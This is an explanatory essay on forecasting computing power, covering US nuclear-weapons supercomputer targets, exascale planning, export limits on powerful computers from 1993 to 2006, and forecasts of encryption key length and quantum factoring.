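A computer's peak speed is the number of operations per second it could do if every processor were always busy. In practice, processors spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from each other. They wait less on the Linpack benchmark because it reuses data they have already fetched, and the ASCI machines ran it at 55% to 82% of their peak speed.

The programs that the laboratories used did much worse. Schwitters and colleagues found that they reached between about 0.5% and 15% of peak, and said that this was normal for scientific and engineering work elsewhere. At those rates, Purple would have delivered between about 0.5 and 14 teraFLOP/s. The National Academies reported higher efficiency at the first three ASCI sites, whose machines could each sustain more than one teraFLOP/s on real applications. For the two Blue machines, that is roughly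 a third of peak. Efficiency varies so widely because it depends on how often a program needs data stored far from the processor.

The *Supplement to the President's FY 2005 Budget* reported that the sustained speed of scientific programs had "continued to decline" as a fraction of peak. It said this was because the largest systems were hundreds of times bigger than commercial ones and needed specialised software to use them well, and because their memory and networks had not kept up with their processors. The same passage says that processors had followed Moore's Law by becoming more than 100,000 times as fast in a decade. That would be a doubling every seven months, far faster than either version of Moore's Law, and it shows how loosely officials used the term.

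This affects the 1994 estimate, which used the Cray's peak speed. A 100 teraFLOP/s machine would have been as fast as Christensen and McMillan intended if it ran weapons programs at the same share of its peak as the Cray. At a third of that share, a four-day simulation would have taken twelve days. Larzelere says in one place that the two had called for 100 teraFLOP/s of "sustained" computing power, and Purple fell far short of that on the weapons programs if the JASON range applied to it. BlueGene/L sustained more than 100 teraFLOP/s for seven hours in 2005, but on a different kind of problem, a simulation of molten tantalum turning solid.

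The managers knew about the problem. When they ordered the Blue machines, with a nominal speed of 3 teraFLOP/s, they required one teraFLOP/s on a test program that resembled weapons work more closely than Linpack. They also specified how much memory and network capacity each machine should have relative to its speed. For Purple they asked for at least half a byte of memory per FLOP/s, and got it. BlueGene/L had less than a tenth of a byte per FLOP/s, which partly explains why it was so fast for its price but awkward to use for some programs.

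The 1994 figure of 100 teraFLOP/s was a reasonable basis for ordering computers, but the laboratories got useful results before reaching it, and it was not enough for long. Livermore completed the first three-dimensional simulation of an exploding primary in November 1999, just ahead of its deadline, using 1,024 of Blue Pacific's processors for more than 20 days. In 2002, the laboratories simulated the explosion of a complete weapon. In 2003, before Purple existed, the JASON reviewers judged that the computers still could not resolve some important processes and that scientists did not understand turbulence and mixing well enough. They expected the hardest jobs to need a petaFLOP/s within ten years.

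### Warnings that the acceleration could not last

The JASON reviewers saw no credible "road map" to a petaFLOP/s machine. They wrote that one built with existing designs might need on the order of 100,000 processors, and they doubted that programs would run well on so many or that the machine would stay up long enough to finish a job. They also worried that users already wanted about twice as much computer time as the laboratories had, and they thought the department should buy more mid-sized machines soon.

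An undated slide, *U.S. National Security Community Needs to Address Major Speed Bump Ahead*, described ASCI as "at its limit for acceleration" and listed the obstacles as cost, electricity, floor space, software that would not scale, and fewer manufacturers to choose from.

Electricity use was already a problem. ASCI Red used 1.6 megawatts to deliver about 2 teraFLOP/s, by Larzelere's figures, so a 100-teraFLOP/s machine built the same way would have needed about 80 megawatts. Q was much more efficient, delivering 20 teraFLOP/s from 2.5 megawatts, but it took up more than eight times as much floor space as ASCI Red. Japan's Earth Simulator, which overtook the American machines in 2002, used 10 megawatts for 40 teraFLOP/s and reportedly cost $350 million. BlueGene/L's designers instead combined many slower processors that drew little power, aiming to keep the whole machine under one megawatt.

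The warnings were right about the obstacles but too pessimistic about the timing. In 2008, five years after the JASON report, Los Alamos had Roadrunner, a petaFLOP/s machine with 122,400 processor cores, very close to the number that had worried the reviewers.

### Planning for an exaflop

The first teraFLOP/s machine appeared in December 1996 and the first petaFLOP/s machine in mid-2008, eleven and a half years later. If the next factor of a thousand took as long, the first exaFLOP/s machine would appear in late 2019. By 2010, planners at the Department of Energy were working towards a slightly earlier date, 2018.

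DARPA had already asked a group under Peter Kogge of the University of Notre Dame whether 2015 was possible. The group's *ExaScale Computing Study* (2008) named four obstacles: power, memory, the difficulty of writing programs that do a billion things at once, and how often parts of so large a machine would fail. Power was the worst. At Roadrunner's efficiency, an exaFLOP/s would have needed more than two gigawatts, about the output of two large nuclear reactors. The group took 20 megawatts as a practical limit for one computing centre. That allows 20 trillionths of a joule per operation, including the energy to fetch the numbers, which can easily exceed the energy for the arithmetic. Even the group's most aggressive design, using the silicon technology it expected for about 2015, would have needed 67 megawatts.

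ASCI had not faced this problem in the same form, because Dennard scaling lasted for most of its first decade. After that scaling ended, the National Research Council's *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011) forecast that the speed of a single processor, which had grown about 100-fold per decade before 2004, would grow only about twofold per decade. It estimated that the "expectation gap" between the speed people had come to expect and the speed they would get was already about tenfold in 2010 and would reach a thousandfold by 2020. The report recommended that the government invest in parallel programming and more efficient designs. Supercomputers already used many processors, so the forecast did not apply to them directly, but it meant that their designers would have to get nearly all of their extra speed from more parallel hardware, which would draw more power.

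The department's target date had slipped to 2023 by the time it set up its Exascale Computing Project in 2016, though it soon brought the date forward to 2021. The project's first director, Paul Messina, had run ASCI from 1998, and the project revived ASCI's methods and the name PathForward. In 2017, six companies received $258 million through the new PathForward to develop the parts. The first machine was supposed to be Aurora, at Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago, but manufacturing problems at Intel delayed it.

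Frontier, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, was the first machine to exceed one exaFLOP/s in an official result. In May 2022 it ran Linpack at 1.1 exaFLOP/s, using 21 megawatts. It did most of its arithmetic on more than 37,000 graphics processors, chips whose many simple arithmetic units do more work per joule than conventional processors. Researchers had reported in 2021 that China already had two machines of this class, but their owners never submitted official results. The nuclear laboratories got their own exaflop machine, El Capitan at Livermore, in 2024.

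Useful speed remained far below peak speed. HPCG, a newer test, spends most of its time fetching data, as many simulations do. Frontier ran it at about 14 petaFLOP/s, or 0.8% of peak, near the bottom of the range the JASON reviewers had found two decades earlier.

### The trend before and after 2008

The TOP500 list has ranked the world's fastest computers by their Linpack speed twice a year since 1993. In June of that year, the leading machine ran at 59.7 gigaFLOP/s. Roadrunner led in June 2008 with 1.03 petaFLOP/s, and Frontier led in June 2022 with 1.1 exaFLOP/s. The 500th-ranked machines on the same three lists ran at 0.42 gigaFLOP/s, 9 teraFLOP/s and 1.65 petaFLOP/s. The table gives the doubling times these figures imply, with the period from 2008 to 2022 also split at June 2013.

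| Period | Fastest machine | 500th machine |
|---|---|---|
| 1993 to 2008 | 13 months | 13 months |
| 2008 to 2022 | 17 months | 22 months |
| of which 2008 to 2013 | 12 months | 18 months |
| of which 2013 to 2022 | 22 months | 26 months |

As the first row shows, supercomputers were improving much faster than Moore's Law, because buyers everywhere were adding processors as well as waiting for better ones. At a doubling every 13 months, the 9.2 doublings that ASCI needed would have taken until late 2004, almost exactly its deadline, which makes its achievement look less exceptional. ASCI helped to create the trend at the top of the list by buying several of the record-setting machines, but the 500th-ranked machine improved at the same pace, which is harder to attribute to one American programme. The "Status Quo" line on ASCI's graph was probably too low, though the TOP500 list was only a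 year and a half old in 1994, too short a record for the planners to rely on.

The lower rows show how hard it was to see the slowdown in the speeds of the fastest machines. In June 2013, the leader was China's Tianhe-2, at 33.9 petaFLOP/s. Anyone who extended the previous five years' trend from there would have forecast an exaFLOP/s for the first half of 2018, just as the department had planned. Kogge's group had explained five years earlier why power would be an obstacle, but its effect was not yet visible in the record speeds. The doubling time for the 500th machine's speed, however, had already lengthened from 13 months to 18, perhaps because owners of ordinary machines could not overcome the problem by spending more, as governments could.

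The fastest government supercomputers gained speed partly by using more electricity. Frontier was about 1,070 times as fast as Roadrunner. It used nine times as much power and did about 120 times as much work per joule, so roughly three of the ten doublings in speed came from using more power. Another ninefold increase in power would take a single computer to about 190 megawatts.

Once the planners had accepted a limit of 20 megawatts, they needed to forecast efficiency rather than speed. Reaching an exaFLOP/s within that limit took about 6.8 doublings from Roadrunner's efficiency. Efficiency doubled about every two years between Roadrunner and Frontier, which fits the actual date, but nobody could have measured that rate in 2008. A planner then would have had to rely on the past rate of improvement. The engineer Jonathan Koomey and his colleagues found in 2011 that the efficiency of computers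 had doubled about every 1.6 years since the 1940s, and at that rate the machine would have been ready in early 2019. Forecasting efficiency instead of speed would therefore have removed only about a year of the department's error. The other three years came from assuming that efficiency would keep improving as it had before Dennard scaling ended.

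## Export limits on powerful computers, 1993 to 2006

While the US Department of Energy was paying for faster progress than Moore's Law predicted, the Department of Commerce was trying to keep fast computers out of foreign weapons programmes. Exporters needed a licence to sell any computer above a set speed to certain countries. Ordinary computers kept getting faster, so the government kept raising the limit, which grew almost sevenfold between August 2000 and January 2002.

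### The rule and the country tiers

The rule rated computers in MTOPS, or millions of theoretical operations per second. The rating came from a formula applied to the computer's design, not from timing it on a real program. *Export Controls* (1999), a report by Congress's auditors, the GAO, lists a rating of 1,750 MTOPS for one Intel Pentium III Xeon processor due in 2000 and 12,251 for a computer with eight of them. The eight-processor computer rated only seven times as high because the formula gave less than full credit for extra processors.

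In 1992, exporters needed a licence for any computer above 195 MTOPS. McLoughlin and Fergusson (2006), in *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy*, explain that this was fairly simple to enforce when the world had only a few supercomputers, almost all of them American. The limit rose to 1,500 MTOPS in 1994. President Clinton had decided in 1993 that the government should review the controls periodically, and a review in 1995 led to a new system the following January, which sorted countries into four tiers:

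- Tier 1, mainly Western Europe, Canada, Japan and Australia, needed no licence.
- Tier 2, which included most of Latin America and South-East Asia, needed one above 10,000 MTOPS.
- Tier 3, 50 countries including China, Russia, India and Israel, needed one above 7,000 MTOPS for civilian buyers and above 2,000 for military buyers.
- Tier 4, which included Iran, Iraq and Libya, could buy essentially nothing.

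Exporters had to decide for themselves whether a buyer in tier 3 was civilian. According to GAO's *Export Controls* (1998), a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory soon obtained 17 computers illegally, and an IBM subsidiary pleaded guilty and paid an $8.5 million fine. In November 1997, Congress required exporters to notify the Commerce Department before sending any computer above 2,000 MTOPS to a tier 3 country, and to get a licence if Commerce, Defense, Energy or State objected within ten days.

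The President could raise the licensing limits on his own authority, but to raise the level for advance notice, he had to send Congress a report and wait six months. Congress later cut the wait to 60 days. The report had to cover the availability of such computers from other countries, all their potential military uses, and what those uses would mean for national security. The waiting period made some forecasting necessary. If speed doubles every 18 months, computers become 26% faster in six months, so a level that matched the market when the President announced it would be out of date when it took effect.

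### The study behind the 1996 limits

The government based the 1996 limits largely on a study it had commissioned from Stanford University. In that study, *Building on the Basics*, Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart (1995) argued that export limits make sense only if some important military problems require powerful computers, hostile countries have the expertise to work on those problems, and the computers can be controlled.

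These conditions set a range for the limit. The lower bound was the speed below which computers were too common, too small or too easy to resell for anyone to track. The upper bound was the lowest speed above the lower bound at which an important military use began. If the lower bound ever rose past the speeds that important military uses required, no limit could be both enforceable and useful.

Goodman and his colleagues put the lower bound at 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS in mid-1995. They expected it to reach about 7,500 by late 1996 or 1997 and to pass 16,000 before the end of the decade. They found a group of military research uses starting at about 7,000 MTOPS and a group of battlefield and other operational uses starting at about 10,000. By their forecast, uncontrollable computers would therefore pass the starting level for the research uses within about two years and the starting level for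 the operational uses by 2000. They advised the government to review the limit at least once a year.

The limit of 7,000 MTOPS for civilian buyers in tier 3 countries fits this analysis. The limit for military buyers was 2,000 MTOPS, a level the study had already called uncontrollable, and GAO found that officials could not explain how they had chosen it. The number of licences issued fell from 395 in fiscal 1995 to 42 in fiscal 1997.

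GAO also criticised the study. The study had offered no empirical evidence that computers below its lower bound could not be controlled. It argued that tracking them would cost too much but did not estimate the cost, and its figures for the number of units at which tracking becomes difficult ranged from 200 to several thousand. The government had also asked for an assessment of what countries of concern could do with fast computers, but the study covered only American military uses. Its main author said that the government did not have the data for more.

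The forecast is hard to check because the law did not define "uncontrollable" or "widely available", and GAO could not tell in 1999 how officials were applying the terms. An eight-processor Pentium computer rated about 9,000 MTOPS in October 1999, well short of 16,000, but the study had also counted larger commercial machines.

### Why the limit outran Moore's Law

The table gives the licensing limits for tier 3, in MTOPS.

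| Announced | Civilian buyers | Military buyers |
|---|---|---|
| In force from January 1996 | 7,000 | 2,000 |
| July 1999 | 12,300 | 6,500 (from January 2000) |
| February 2000 | 20,000 | 12,500 (from August 2000) |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | 190,000 |

For civilian buyers, the limit rose 27-fold in six years, doubling about every 15 months on average. Despite the advice to review it yearly, the government left the limit unchanged for three and a half years and then raised it five times in the next two and a half.

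The limit rose especially steeply between August 2000 and January 2002, from 28,000 to 190,000 MTOPS. That is a factor of 6.8 in 17 months, or a doubling about every six months. If the limit had followed Moore's Law from August 2000, it would have reached about 46,000 MTOPS with a doubling time of 24 months, or 54,000 with 18.

Most of the difference came from which computer officials chose to match. They set each limit at or just above the rating of a particular machine they expected to be widely available soon.

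| Limit | Computer it was based on | Processors | MTOPS per processor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12,300 (July 1999) | Pentium III Xeon machine expected in mid-2000 | 8 | about 1,530 |
| 28,000 (August 2000) | 26,000-MTOPS machine expected in early 2001 | 8 | 3,250 |
| 190,000 (January 2002) | Itanium server expected in early 2002 | 32 | about 5,940 |

Between the last two rows, the rating per processor rose by a factor of 1.8. At that rate it doubles about every 20 months, which is close to Moore's Law. The number of processors quadrupled. If the government had kept to eight-processor machines, the limit in January 2002 would have been under 50,000 MTOPS.

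Officials had also become much quicker to call a computer uncontrollable. The Stanford study had allowed up to two years after a product's launch for the market to mature. By 2000, the government was using manufacturers' forecasts of what they would produce in the next six months, according to GAO's *Export Controls* (2000). If speed doubles every 18 months, moving the reference point from two years after launch to six months before it allows a limit about three times as high.

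The January 2001 increase may also have been partly political. Clinton was about to leave office and said he favoured ending the controls because no meaningful standard existed, but he kept them because the law required it.

### The case for raising the limits

The Commerce Department gave four reasons for the 1996 change: technology was advancing quickly, fast computers were widely available, the government could do little to control them, and they had few national security uses that slower machines could not handle. It argued that a lack of computing power was not what held back other countries' weapons production.

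The computer industry argued that export controls could weaken national security. The armed forces increasingly bought commercial technology, and manufacturers used revenue from sales to develop the next generation. If licensing delays drove customers to foreign suppliers, those suppliers would have more to spend on research and might overtake American companies.

The evidence for this was fairly weak in the 1990s. GAO reported that tier 3 countries bought only about 6% of US exports of powerful computers between January 1996 and September 1997. American companies and their partners dominated the world market, and their main competitors, in Japan and Germany, worked under similar controls. However, the industry expected the Chinese market to matter in the long run.

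The forecast behind the last increase in the table was also wrong. An industry coalition asked for a higher limit in August 2001 and told Defense officials that 32-processor Itanium servers would flood the market early the next year. The President's report named ten companies as sources. GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) reports that when auditors contacted these companies, only Unisys was making such a server as of May 2002. Other companies planned to wait until 2003 or later, or had no plans to make one, because there was little software or demand for such powerful machines.

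The Commerce Department had not formally studied foreign supply, although its regulations provided for such a study. Its own licensing records also gave it reason to doubt that the old limit needed changing. In 2001 it received only 16 applications to export computers of 85,000 MTOPS or more and approved 15 of them, including six for China, so the limit was hardly stopping trade.

Commerce replied that the market "may not have materialized as quickly as anticipated" but that controls still had to reflect widespread computing capability. Intel's processor did exist, and buyers could link many such processors together. This moved the argument from the servers to what people could build from smaller computers.

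### Linked computers and a new measure

A licence limit applies to one machine at a time. By the late 1990s, universities and laboratories were clustering ordinary computers, which means connecting them with commercial network equipment and dividing a problem among them. GAO reported in 2000 that people had built clusters of up to about 70,000 MTOPS from readily available parts, two and a half times the limit for tier 3 that year. Its report pictured a cluster at a research centre in India, a tier 3 country. Lawrence Livermore warned in an analysis that ignoring clusters "leads to a false sense of security".

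In 1995, the Stanford study said little about clustering beyond recommending more work on it. In 2000, GAO concluded that clustering had made the whole system of controls ineffective. GAO took a somewhat different position in its 2002 report, criticising the government for letting countries buy powerful computers that they had struggled to build themselves. Commerce responded by quoting GAO's 2000 conclusion.

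The two positions are compatible if the limit is seen as a way to hinder other countries' computing rather than prevent it. Officials at Los Alamos told GAO that clusters were easier to build than to run. Without a manufacturer's software, operators had to schedule hundreds of jobs and move data by hand. Some calculations also run poorly on clusters because the parts of the calculation must constantly exchange data. A country denied a large server could still do most of the same work, but more slowly and with more skilled staff.

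Even within the government, departments disagreed about how much worse computer clusters were than single powerful machines. A Defense Department study of October 2001 found that clusters did not match the overall performance of single machines from American manufacturers. The State Department thought the two were equivalent for the vast majority of uses, and pointed out that the nuclear laboratories were moving to clusters. Neither department published an estimate of how much time a foreign weapons programme would lose if it had to use a cluster.

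GAO called MTOPS itself outdated. The rating depended heavily on a processor's clock speed and did not account for how fast a computer could fetch data from memory or move it between processors. A group of government, industry and academic experts had found in 1997 that actual performance could differ from the rating by a factor of two. Officials could not drop the measure, because Congress had written it into the 1997 law.

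In December 2005, the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of countries that coordinate their export controls, adopted a replacement called Adjusted Peak Performance. The United States followed in February 2006. The new measure counts additions and multiplications on numbers at least 64 bits long, the kind of arithmetic that scientific simulations use. Its unit is the weighted teraflop, one teraFLOP/s adjusted for the type of processor. Each operation counts as 0.9 on a vector processor and 0.3 on any other processor. Vector processors apply one instruction to a whole row of numbers and were typical of specialised supercomputers.

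A computer built from ordinary processors therefore rated only a third as high as a vector machine with the same peak speed. This focused the controls on specialised machines, which fewer companies made and governments could more easily track. But the new measure was still based on the theoretical speed of equipment sold as a unit. Critics cited by McLoughlin and Fergusson said that moving from MTOPS to teraflops merely replaced one measure of speed with another.

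### Whether the limit matched the danger

Even an accurate forecast of when ordinary computers will reach a legal limit does not show whether exceeding that limit is dangerous. The same is true of later thresholds on the computing used to train AI. To judge the danger, officials need to know what a particular country could do with a faster computer that it cannot already do.

*Export Controls* (Johnson, 2000), a GAO official's testimony to the Senate, listed the speeds of computers used for various American military purposes. The table compares some of these speeds with the limit for military buyers in tier 3.

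| Military use | Speed of computers used (MTOPS) | Year the limit passed this level |
|---|---|---|
| Designing the Joint Strike Fighter | 4,000 to 6,000 | 2000 |
| Modelling shallow seabeds for submarine design | 8,000 to 9,000 | 2000 |
| Simulating turbulence around aircraft in extreme conditions | 15,500 to 17,500 | 2000 |
| Processing signals from underwater microphones towed by ships | about 120,000 | 2002 |

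The limit passed the first three of these levels within a single year. This is less alarming than it looks, because the levels reflect the computers American users had. Those users tended to use the fastest computers they could afford, and many could have managed with slower ones. Engineers designed the F-22, then the most advanced American fighter, on a Cray supercomputer rated at 958 MTOPS. By 2004, most new desktop computers were rated between 6,000 and 12,000 MTOPS.

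Nuclear weapons show even more clearly that the danger did not rise in step with computer speed. The Department of Energy concluded in June 1998 that the value of a fast computer to a weapons programme depended on how complex the weapon was and whether the programme had good data from past tests. A country making its first simple weapons could design them on personal computers, so no realistic limit would have stopped it. India and Pakistan had just carried out nuclear tests, and the new data meant that they might make better use of computers rated at 1,000 to 4,000 MTOPS, even though the computers were no faster than before.

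Goodman, Wolcott and Homer followed up the Stanford study with *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy* (1998). They asked the US security agencies which countries could use powerful computers for which military purposes, but got few answers. Without that information, the government could not say which uses it most needed to prevent. The President's report of August 2000 covered only 22 of the 172 military uses that the follow-up study had identified for computers up to the new limit. Defense officials told GAO that they had chosen the level for the 2002 increase based on the market and what they thought they could control. Computers up to that level met 98% of the Defense Department's own military computing needs.

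One reasonable defence of this approach is that a limit nobody can enforce offers no protection, however dangerous the computers above it are. The President acknowledged in his July 1999 report that computers in the newly permitted range had important military uses and would have needed controls if they had not been so widely available. The argument is convincing for machines that any dealer could sell or assemble, but much less so for a 32-processor server that one company made and hardly anyone had bought.

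Even when export limits cannot keep a computer from an adversary, knowing what the adversary could do with it helps the armed forces prepare. GAO repeatedly asked the Defense Department for such an assessment. The government changed its measure of computer performance in 2006, but GAO's *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006) found that the report to Congress on the new limit again did not fully address foreign availability, military uses and the effect on national security.

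## How long an encryption key must be

Export officials could raise their limit when ordinary computers exceeded it. People who encrypt data can't correct a bad forecast as easily, because an adversary who has copied an encrypted message can keep it until computers are fast enough to break it. Medical records and state secrets may have to stay private for decades, so whoever chooses the encryption must estimate how much computing power an attacker will have over that time.

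An encryption key is a secret string of bits, each a 0 or a 1. If the encryption method has no weakness, an attacker can only try one key after another, and on average has to test half of them. Each extra bit doubles the number of keys, so each doubling of the attacker's computing power cancels one bit:

bits lost per year = 1 / doubling time in years

With a doubling time of 18 months, a key loses two-thirds of a bit a year, or about 13 bits in 20 years.

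### Keys to last twenty years

In the mid-1990s, US export rules generally limited mass-market encryption software to 40-bit keys. The software industry wanted to sell stronger products abroad, and its trade group, the Business Software Alliance, supported a meeting of cryptographers and computer scientists in Chicago in November 1995. The resulting report, *Minimal Key Lengths for Symmetric Ciphers to Provide Adequate Commercial Security* (Blaze, Diffie and colleagues, 1996), estimated how quickly various attackers could find a key. Its 56-bit estimates apply to the Data Encryption Standard (DES), which the US government had adopted in 1977.

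| Attacker | Budget | Time to find a 40-bit key | Time to find a 56-bit key | Bits needed in late 1995 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small business | $10,000 | 12 minutes | 556 days | 55 |
| Corporate department | $300,000 | 0.18 seconds | 3 hours | 60 |
| Big company | $10 million | 0.005 seconds | 6 minutes | 70 |
| Intelligence agency | $300 million | 0.0002 seconds | 12 seconds | 75 |

The small business uses programmable chips that anyone can buy, and the other three design their own. A 75-bit key is 19 bits longer than a DES key, so searching for it takes about 524,000 times as long. The intelligence agency would need about 70 days instead of 12 seconds, at a cost of about $19 million per key, so it would do this only for very valuable secrets.

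Blaze and colleagues took Moore's Law to mean that the computing power available at a given cost doubles every 18 months. To keep data secure for 20 years, they added about 14 bits to the key length and rounded the total up to 90. They could be generous because encrypting with a 128-bit key takes little more computing than encrypting with a 40-bit one.

Applying the same rule backwards suggests that the DES key was too short from the start. A 75-bit key in 1995 corresponds to a 61-bit key in 1975, five bits longer than the DES key.

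### The breaking of DES

In 1997, volunteers on the internet found a DES key after searching for about four months. In 1998, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, broke DES with a machine it had built. *Selecting Cryptographic Key Sizes* (Lenstra and Verheul, 2001) puts the machine's cost at $130,000 and its search time at 112 hours.

They also compared designs for such machines with a trend in which speed at a given cost doubles every 18 months. A 1980 design would have cost $50 million and taken two days per key, so a $1 million version would have taken 100 days. By 1993, the trend should have cut that to about six hours. The cryptographer Michael Wiener published a $1 million design that year with a search time of 3.5 hours, so the extrapolation slightly underestimated the speed.

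For 1998, however, the trend implied that $130,000 would buy a machine that took 4.6 hours. The machine actually built was 24 times slower. Paul Kocher, who helped design it, told Lenstra and Verheul that the project was so small that each doubling of its budget would have quadrupled its speed. The trend was therefore a better guide to what a well-funded attacker could do than to what anyone had publicly done. Judging by Wiener's design, someone who kept using DES until the first public break, in 1997, would have abandoned it about four years too late. Intelligence agencies may have been further ahead. After Wiener presented his design, somebody offered him a similar machine, already five years old, for 85% of the price.

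### A formula for key length

Arjen Lenstra worked at Citibank and Eric Verheul at the accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers. They wanted a method whose assumptions anyone could inspect and change. Their formula for the number of bits a key needs in order to be safe until year *y* is

key length = 56 + (y − s) × (12/m + t/b) − log₂(v)

The formula starts from the 56 bits of DES, and *s* is the last year in which the user was willing to trust it. Lenstra and Verheul chose 1982, five years after its adoption, when the first review of the standard was due. Computing power per dollar doubles every *m* months, and they set *m* at 18. Attackers' budgets double every *b* years, and they set *b* at ten because the US economy had doubled roughly every ten years in current dollars. The switch *t* is 1 if budgets matter and 0 if computing power grows regardless of price. The last term adjusts for methods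 that run slower than DES, and is zero if the speed is the same.

For 2030, the formula gives

56 + (2030 − 1982) × (1/1.5 + 1/10) = 56 + 48 × 0.767 = 92.8

or 93 bits, as in the paper's own table. The answer changes surprisingly little with the assumptions.

| Assumption | Bits needed for 2030 |
|---|---|
| Lenstra and Verheul's settings | 93 |
| Computing per dollar doubles every 24 months | 85 |
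| Computing per dollar doubles every 12 months | 109 |
| DES trusted until 1995 | 83 |

Over 48 years, doubling every 12 months gives an attacker almost 17 million times as much computing as doubling every 24 months. A defender can offset this difference by adding 24 bits to the key. The Advanced Encryption Standard, which replaced DES in 2001, has keys of at least 128 bits, more than any row of the table requires. By Lenstra and Verheul's formula, 128 bits would be enough until 2075.

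Price-performance has sometimes grown much more slowly than assumed. In 2017, AI Impacts found a doubling time of about 3.6 years. At that rate, the key length an attacker can break grows by less than three bits in a decade, instead of nearly seven. Overestimating this growth is harmless because it only makes the key longer than necessary.

The two recommendations differ mainly in the attacker they assume. For 1996, Lenstra and Verheul's formula gives 67 bits, while Blaze and colleagues recommended 75. Under Moore's Law, computing power takes 12 years to grow enough to make up that 8-bit difference. Lenstra and Verheul started from what businesses had found acceptable in 1982, and Blaze and colleagues started from what an intelligence agency could do with $300 million.

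### Better ways to factor numbers

DES is a symmetric method, in which the sender and receiver share one secret key. Public-key methods let anyone encrypt a message with a published key, but only the key's owner can decrypt it. Computers use these methods to agree on shared keys and to sign documents and software. In RSA, the best-known public-key method, the public key contains the product of two large prime numbers, and anyone who can find those primes can break the encryption.

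Factoring is much faster than trying every possible prime. The best method, the number field sieve, dates from 1988, and its running time grows roughly in proportion to

L(n) = exp(1.923 × (ln n)^(1/3) × (ln ln n)^(2/3))

where *n* is the number to factor. This grows far more slowly than a doubling per bit, so RSA keys have to be much longer than symmetric ones. In August 1999, researchers factored a 512-bit RSA number with about a fiftieth of the computing needed to find a 56-bit DES key in software.

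Methods for breaking RSA keys also kept improving. Lenstra and Verheul listed about 15 advances since the early 1970s and found that, over 25 years, these had helped attackers about as much as faster hardware had. They therefore assumed that better methods would halve the work needed to break a given RSA key every 18 months. Combined with the hardware trend, this doubles an attacker's effective computing power every nine months. For 2030, they recommended RSA keys of at least 2,493 bits. If they had assumed better hardware and bigger budgets but no better methods, their formula would have given only about 1,640 bits. Better methods similarly reduce the computing needed to train an AI model.

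This trend in methods was steady enough to extrapolate because it consisted of many modest improvements. Attacks on other systems improved in jumps or not at all. In the 1980s, a new kind of attack broke a family of public-key systems based on the knapsack problem. For elliptic curves, another basis for public keys, nobody had found a substantially better general attack in about 20 years. Lenstra and Verheul therefore gave two elliptic-curve key lengths for 2030: 176 bits if there was still no such attack, and 215 bits if attacks improved as fast as factoring methods.

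Lenstra and Verheul's RSA figures have proved cautious, at least against published attacks. In 2020, researchers factored an 829-bit RSA number, a record at the time. According to Lenstra and Verheul's table, a key of that length was good enough only until about 1997.

### NIST's dated guidance

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sets encryption standards for US civilian agencies, used this kind of reasoning in its 2005 guidance to set the years for which each level of security strength would be acceptable. A method's security strength is the length of a symmetric key that would take about as much work to break. The table compares NIST's dates with the ones implied by Lenstra and Verheul's main model.

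| Strength in bits | NIST's 2005 date | Model's date for a symmetric key | Matching RSA key | Model's date for that RSA key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | until 2010 | 2013 | 1,024 bits | about 2002 |
| 112 | until 2030 | 2055 | 2,048 bits | about 2023 |
| 128 | after 2030 | 2075 | 3,072 bits | about 2038 |

NIST left a large margin for symmetric keys from 112 bits upwards, but none for RSA. One reason is that NIST matched RSA keys to symmetric keys according to the attacks known at the time, while the model assumes that factoring will keep getting easier. Lenstra and Verheul had seen NIST's planned sizes and warned that they would have to grow much faster if the trend continued. But they also gave a second set of figures, based on the cost of the attacker's equipment. Factoring needs computers with plenty of memory, whereas cheap special-purpose chips can search for symmetric keys. On that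 basis, a 2,016-bit RSA key is enough for 2030, which fits NIST's date.

Scheduling the retirement of a key length in advance gives manufacturers and agencies time to replace their equipment, though not always enough. NIST allowed 1,024-bit RSA keys for new signatures until the end of 2013, three years after its original deadline.

### Quantum computers

Lenstra and Verheul left quantum computers out of their model because it was unclear whether anyone could build a useful one. The mathematician Peter Shor had shown in 1994 that such a machine could factor large numbers efficiently. Elliptic-curve systems are vulnerable to the same kind of attack.

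Longer RSA keys offer little protection against a quantum attack. Gidney and Ekerå (2019), in *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers in 8 hours using 20 million noisy qubits*, give a formula in which the number of resource-intensive operations grows roughly with the cube of the key length. Doubling an RSA key from 2,048 to 4,096 bits would therefore make a quantum attack about eight times harder. The same change makes an attack using ordinary computers nearly a trillion times harder, according to the number field sieve formula. Symmetric keys are less vulnerable to quantum attack. According to MeriTalk's *NIST Finalizes Post-Quantum Road Map as Agencies Face 2030 Deadlines*, NIST believes that its approved symmetric methods with at least 128 bits of strength also meet its lowest category of security against such attacks.

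Planners therefore want to know how large a quantum computer would have to be to break RSA-2048, a common key size. A quantum computer's basic units, physical qubits, make frequent errors, so it has to combine many of them into each reliable "logical" qubit. *Factoring 2048 bit RSA integers with a half-million-qubit modular atomic processor* (2026) reports that the estimated size fell from about a billion physical qubits in 2010 to about a million in 2025.

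Much of that fall came after 2019. Gidney (2025), in *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers with less than a million noisy qubits*, assumed the same hardware as the 2019 paper but needed less than a twentieth of the qubits. He combined several advances:

- An approximate form of arithmetic, which other researchers had published in 2024, reduced the logical qubits needed from about three per bit of the key to little more than half of one. It originally took nearly 1,000 times as many costly operations, and Gidney cut that number more than a hundredfold.
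- A denser error-correcting code stored qubits that were waiting to be used.
- A cheaper way to prepare certain special quantum states left more of the machine free for other work.

A twentyfold fall in six years is a halving about every 17 months, close to the popular version of Moore's Law, although none of it came from better hardware. The comparison somewhat overstates the improvement, because the smaller machine would run for up to a week instead of eight hours. Multiplying qubits by hours gives 160 million for the 2019 estimate and up to 168 million for the 2025 one. The reduction still matters, because a machine with too few qubits can't run the calculation at all, however long it has.

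Estimates fell further in 2026. *The Pinnacle Architecture* (2026) proposed breaking RSA-2048 with about 100,000 qubits by using more efficient error correction. In *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits*, Pappalardo (2026) estimated a need for about 23,000 "cat" qubits, which are designed to make bit flips, one of the two main kinds of error, very rare.

| Estimate | Physical qubits | Running time | Hardware assumed |
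|---|---|---|---|
| Gidney and Ekerå, 2019 | 20 million | 8 hours | Grid with links only between neighbours |
| Gidney, 2025 | under 1 million | under a week | Same as in 2019 |
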